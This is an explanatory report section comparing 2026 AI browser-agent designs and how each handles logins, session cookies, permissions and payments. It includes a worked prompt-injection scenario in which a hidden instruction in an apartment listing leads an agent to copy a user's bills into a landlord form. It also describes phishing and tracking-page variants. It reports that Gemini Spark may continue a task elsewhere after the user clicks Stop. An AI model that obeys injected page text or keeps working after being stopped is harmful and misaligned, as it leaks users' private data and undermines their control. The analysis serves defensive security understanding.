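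## Did the user's own browser replace the remote browser?

By December 2026, the user's own browser had not replaced the remote browser. OpenAI had closed Atlas, but OpenAI's agents could work in the user's own Chrome, in a browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app, or in a remote browser on OpenAI's servers. Google's Gemini Spark could start a task in the user's Chrome and finish it in a remote browser.

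The remote browser also changed during the year. OpenAI's new one could not sign in to accounts when it launched in July, but by December it could sign in with saved passwords and pay for purchases.

### Codex in the user's Chrome

In May 2026, while Atlas was still running, OpenAI released a Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the extension works in the user's existing Chrome profile, so Codex can read and act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks Codex to update a Salesforce account from call notes.

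Chrome lets the extension read and change data on every website, manage downloads, and read the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. But Codex asks before it uses each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Users can turn these questions off, but OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk".

Browsing history has a stricter rule. Codex has to ask each time before using the history, and users can't give it permanent permission. OpenAI warns that a malicious page could make Codex more likely to copy history entries somewhere the user did not intend.

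Permanent permission for a site is riskier than it may appear, because a user who permanently gives an agent access to their mailbox for one task also gives it access during later tasks that have nothing to do with email. Google's origin limits in Chrome, by contrast, apply to a single task.

OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need a login. For public pages, it tells users to try the app's built-in browser first, because that browser doesn't use their Chrome profile. Dane Stuckey had given Atlas users similar advice about logged-out mode.

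### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks.

BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI's James Sun explained the decision on X. He said that asking people to change browsers had proved much harder than adding features to the browser they already used, and that developing a browser did not draw on OpenAI's strengths in models and agents.

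The market figures fit his first reason. Shivam, in *OpenAI is shutting down ChatGPT Atlas*, cites Statcounter's estimate that Chrome had 69.65% of the worldwide browser market in the first half of 2026, Safari 15.31% and Edge 5.21%. But Atlas ran only on macOS. OpenAI never released the Windows, iOS and Android versions it had promised, so most people could not have switched.

OpenAI was also combining its products. The plan to merge Atlas, the desktop app and Codex dates to March 2026, four months before the announcement, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes the closure as more a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing, and links it to a wider effort to cut side projects.

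None of the reasons Sun gave for OpenAI closing Atlas concerns security, although the published attacks on the browser might suggest that motive. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* mentions security updates only to explain why people should not keep using a browser that OpenAI no longer maintains.

OpenAI's next steps are also evidence against a retreat over security. On 31 August it extended the Chrome extension, by then also called the ChatGPT browser extension, to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In October it let ChatGPT read the user's open tabs and, in Work, act in them. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) gives the example of filling out a new dentist's form and adding the appointment to a calendar. The agent could still act on sites where the user was signed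 in, if it had permission.

IBTimes Australia reported that the extension was available on every ChatGPT plan and that its Chrome Web Store listing showed about 7 million users. That figure doesn't measure how many of them let ChatGPT control their tabs. Still, OpenAI promoted the extension two months after closing Atlas, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to keep its agent away from users' logins.

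### A browser inside the desktop app

The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser where the user and the agent see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the agent can work across several tabs, download files and wait while the user signs in. As with the extension, the agent asks before using a site the user hasn't already allowed.

This browser runs on the user's device but keeps its own profile, so it doesn't have Chrome's cookies, open tabs or extensions. In the earlier example of ten signed-in accounts, a hijacked agent could reach only the accounts the user had signed in to inside the app. Brave's separate profile gives similar protection.

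Former Atlas users may have started with more logged-in accounts in the agent's new profile, if they managed to move their sessions. According to OpenAI's release notes, people could export their Atlas cookies and passwords to the desktop app. OpenAI's page on the closure is less clear. It mentions export options for cookies "where available" but also states that active sessions can't be imported into another browser.

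The agent can also suggest moving a task to Chrome when the extension could use an existing login there. This saves the user from signing in again, but the suggestion comes from a model that may have just read a hostile page. Accepting it moves the task from a browser with a few logins to one that may have dozens. Codex would still ask before opening a new site, which gives the user another chance to notice something odd.

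Since 31 August, the agent has also been able to use tools that some websites provide through a system called WebMCP. The user doesn't need to set up a connector. These tools work in the built-in browser but not through the Chrome extension. OpenAI's usual confirmations for sensitive actions still apply.

### The cloud browser in July: public pages only

The third option, the cloud browser, came with ChatGPT Work and runs on a separate computer hosted by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's help page in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. It did not accept login details, use autofill or password managers, or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped. The browser could save cookies but could not use them to sign in.

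These limits were stricter than Operator's, since Operator let users sign in through takeover mode from the start. A hijacked agent in the July cloud browser could not reach any of the user's accounts through a website.

The agent could still reach private data through connectors. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent tracks a package using information from a connected email account and a public tracking page. This task meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: the agent can read private emails, reads a page from an outside company, and types information into that page. A malicious tracking page might request private information from the emails as well as the parcel number.

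On its help page, OpenAI did not explain the limits, but it said they applied "at launch", which suggests that it planned to lift them. The agent could check whether a restaurant had a table available or a nearby shop had an item in stock, but the limits ruled out many useful tasks, such as looking up a bill or paying for anything.

### Signing in from 25 August

Less than seven weeks after launch, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use the cloud browser on some sites that require a login. The company suggested tasks such as signing up for a utility plan, checking the price of an X-ray on an insurer's site and filling out passport renewal forms.

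The later version of OpenAI's help page describes the sign-in process. The fifth step is the ordinary work of a session cookie:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the request, and where the login details will go, for signs of phishing.
3. ChatGPT shows the user a secure form, together with the site's address and a preview of the sign-in form. The user can also inspect the live site.
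4. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site asks for one. These go directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.
5. The site accepts the login and gives the remote browser a session cookie.
6. ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in account. The session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data.

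The phishing check in step 2 guards against an injection that leads the agent to a fake copy of the user's bank site and gets the user to type in their real password. OpenAI's check can miss such a page, so the address shown in step 3 is still worth reading.

The process did not always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test the day after the release. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, and some websites blocked the login. On an iPhone, a site with a simple login worked well. Apple's affiliate dashboard showed a CAPTCHA, so the reviewer had to take over the browser and solve several challenges before the agent could retrieve the data.

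### What hiding the password does not protect

Hiding the password is useful because a prompt injection can't make the model reveal a password it has never seen. This matters most to people who use the same password on several sites.

But Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie left in the cloud browser is enough to get into the account without the password or second factor.

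Suppose a user signs in to their electricity supplier's site on Monday and asks ChatGPT to compare plans. On Thursday they ask it to look for apartments. One listing contains an injected instruction for the agent to open the supplier's site, copy the user's address and recent bills, and enter them in the landlord's enquiry form. Monday's session is still active, so the user sees no sign-in form and enters no security code, and the phishing check has nothing to examine.

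The model might recognise the injection and refuse. If it doesn't, the next safeguard is the permission for each site, which has three settings:

- Under "Always ask", the default, the user reviews each access request. This would not help if they had permanently allowed the supplier's site on Monday.
- Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. The supplier's address is genuine, so it could pass. According to MacStories, the check also considers whether the site is relevant, which would give it a better chance of stopping the attack.
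- Under "Always allow", nothing stops the agent from opening the site. OpenAI advises against this setting.

ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking. Reading a bill is not such an action, though sending an enquiry to a landlord might be. Because the user was looking for an apartment, they could easily approve the enquiry without reading every field.

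The sessions are also tied to the user's ChatGPT account, not to one device. The MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use those logins from a Mac. A thief who got into the ChatGPT account could presumably use them too. Signing out of a site on a laptop normally ends only the laptop's session, so the user also has to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings to end the remote one.

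The August change brought back much of ChatGPT agent's design. The new sign-in form handles passwords more carefully, but logins can again build up in the remote browser.

### Dots: saved passwords and purchases

On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. OpenAI first offered them to some Pro and Business subscribers, then to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 2 December.

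OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot can, with the user's approval, fill in a login saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, so the user doesn't have to type anything. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says the user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

When Claude signs in through 1Password, the session is in the user's own Chrome, next to their other accounts, while a dot's session is on OpenAI's side.

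Users are not expected to watch a dot work. OpenAI describes a dot finding a sales lead overnight. Operator's watch mode, by contrast, paused the agent if the user left a webmail page. OpenAI also says dots have become "less likely to ask for permission you’ve already given". Users can review each step later in an activity list, which may reveal an attack but can't prevent it.

According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says that users must still take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. If this limit holds, an attacker who hijacks a dot would find it harder to lock the owner out of an account, but could still read what is in it.

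Purchases have tighter controls than logins. OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to US Pro subscribers on 13 November. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the shop, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet hides the real card number from both the dot and the shop by giving the shop a substitute.

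An agent can click "Confirm" on a web page, but it can't supply the user's fingerprint. A Wallet approval covers only one purchase, while a login approval gives access to the whole account until the session ends. Wallet may not help if the user has already saved a card with the shop, because the dot could then use the shop's own checkout. OpenAI says a dot is designed to ask before making a payment, but that safeguard depends on the agent behaving as intended.

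### Gemini Spark's two browsers

Google's Gemini Spark is an agent that draws on a user's connected apps, chats and logged-in websites. It can browse in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser. According to Google's help page for auto browse, Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs to connect to it. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing.

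When Spark works in the user's Chrome, it can access logged-in sites and, with permission, saved passwords, just as auto browse can. The computer has to stay awake with Chrome running.

If the user closes the computer, Spark may continue in the remote browser. That browser is new, not a copy of the user's Chrome, so when a site asks for a login, the task stops until the user takes over.

Suppose a user asks Spark to collect receipts from five online shops and closes the laptop after the second. Spark can open the third shop remotely, but it has to wait for the user if the shop requires a login. If the task had been to compare prices on public pages, Spark could have finished without the user.

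A hijacked agent can therefore reach fewer accounts in the remote browser, at least until the user signs in there. Google's help page describes the remote browser as a way to continue when the user's device is unavailable, not as a safety measure.

Having two browsers makes it harder to stop the agent. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Gemini tries to continue the task another way, possibly in the remote browser. To end the task, the user has to cancel it in Spark's text box. A stop button that may only move the task is a poor design, because Google relies on users to monitor the agent. Browsing data can also end up in both browsers, so the user may have to check and clear both.

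### The designs side by side

Other vendors still offered agents on the user's device. Anthropic had made Claude in Chrome generally available, and in August it gave Claude a browser of its own. Perplexity still offered Comet, which BGR listed in July as an alternative to Atlas and the Ninth Circuit described in August as a browser on the customer's machine.

The table shows the main designs. Brave's entry describes its May 2026 test version, and Comet's approval entry comes from the 2025 survey of agents. Where a vendor does not say whether work continues with the computer off, the entry is inferred from where the browser runs.

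| Design | Where the browser runs | Profile | Signed-in accounts | Who approves a new site | Works with the computer off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension | User's device | The user's own | The user's existing logins | The user, by default | No |
| ChatGPT built-in browser | User's device | Separate | Accounts signed in to in the app | The user, by default | No |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, including dots | OpenAI's side | Separate | Accounts signed in to there | The user, by default | Yes |
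| Claude in Chrome | User's device | The user's own | The user's existing logins | An automatic check in the newer side panel, or the user | No |
| Gemini in Chrome, including Spark | User's device | The user's own | The user's existing logins, plus saved passwords with permission | Chrome, with the user asked about sensitive sites | No, but Spark may switch to its remote browser |
| Gemini Spark's remote browser | Remote virtual machine | Separate | Accounts the user signs in to there | The user approves the task | Yes |
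| Brave's AI browsing | User's device | Separate | Accounts signed in to in that profile | Nobody, unless a checker flags the action | No |
| Comet | User's device | The user's Comet profile | Accounts signed in to in Comet | Nobody, as far as reviewers saw | No |

None of these designs lets an agent use the user's existing logins while the user's computer is off. A user who wants an agent to work overnight must either give it new logins in a remote browser or leave the computer on so it can use the existing ones.

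Password managers make the choice between the user's own browser and a remote one less important. In July the cloud browser stopped at every login page. By December a dot could get past many of them with one approval from the user, who could give it on a phone while the computer was off.
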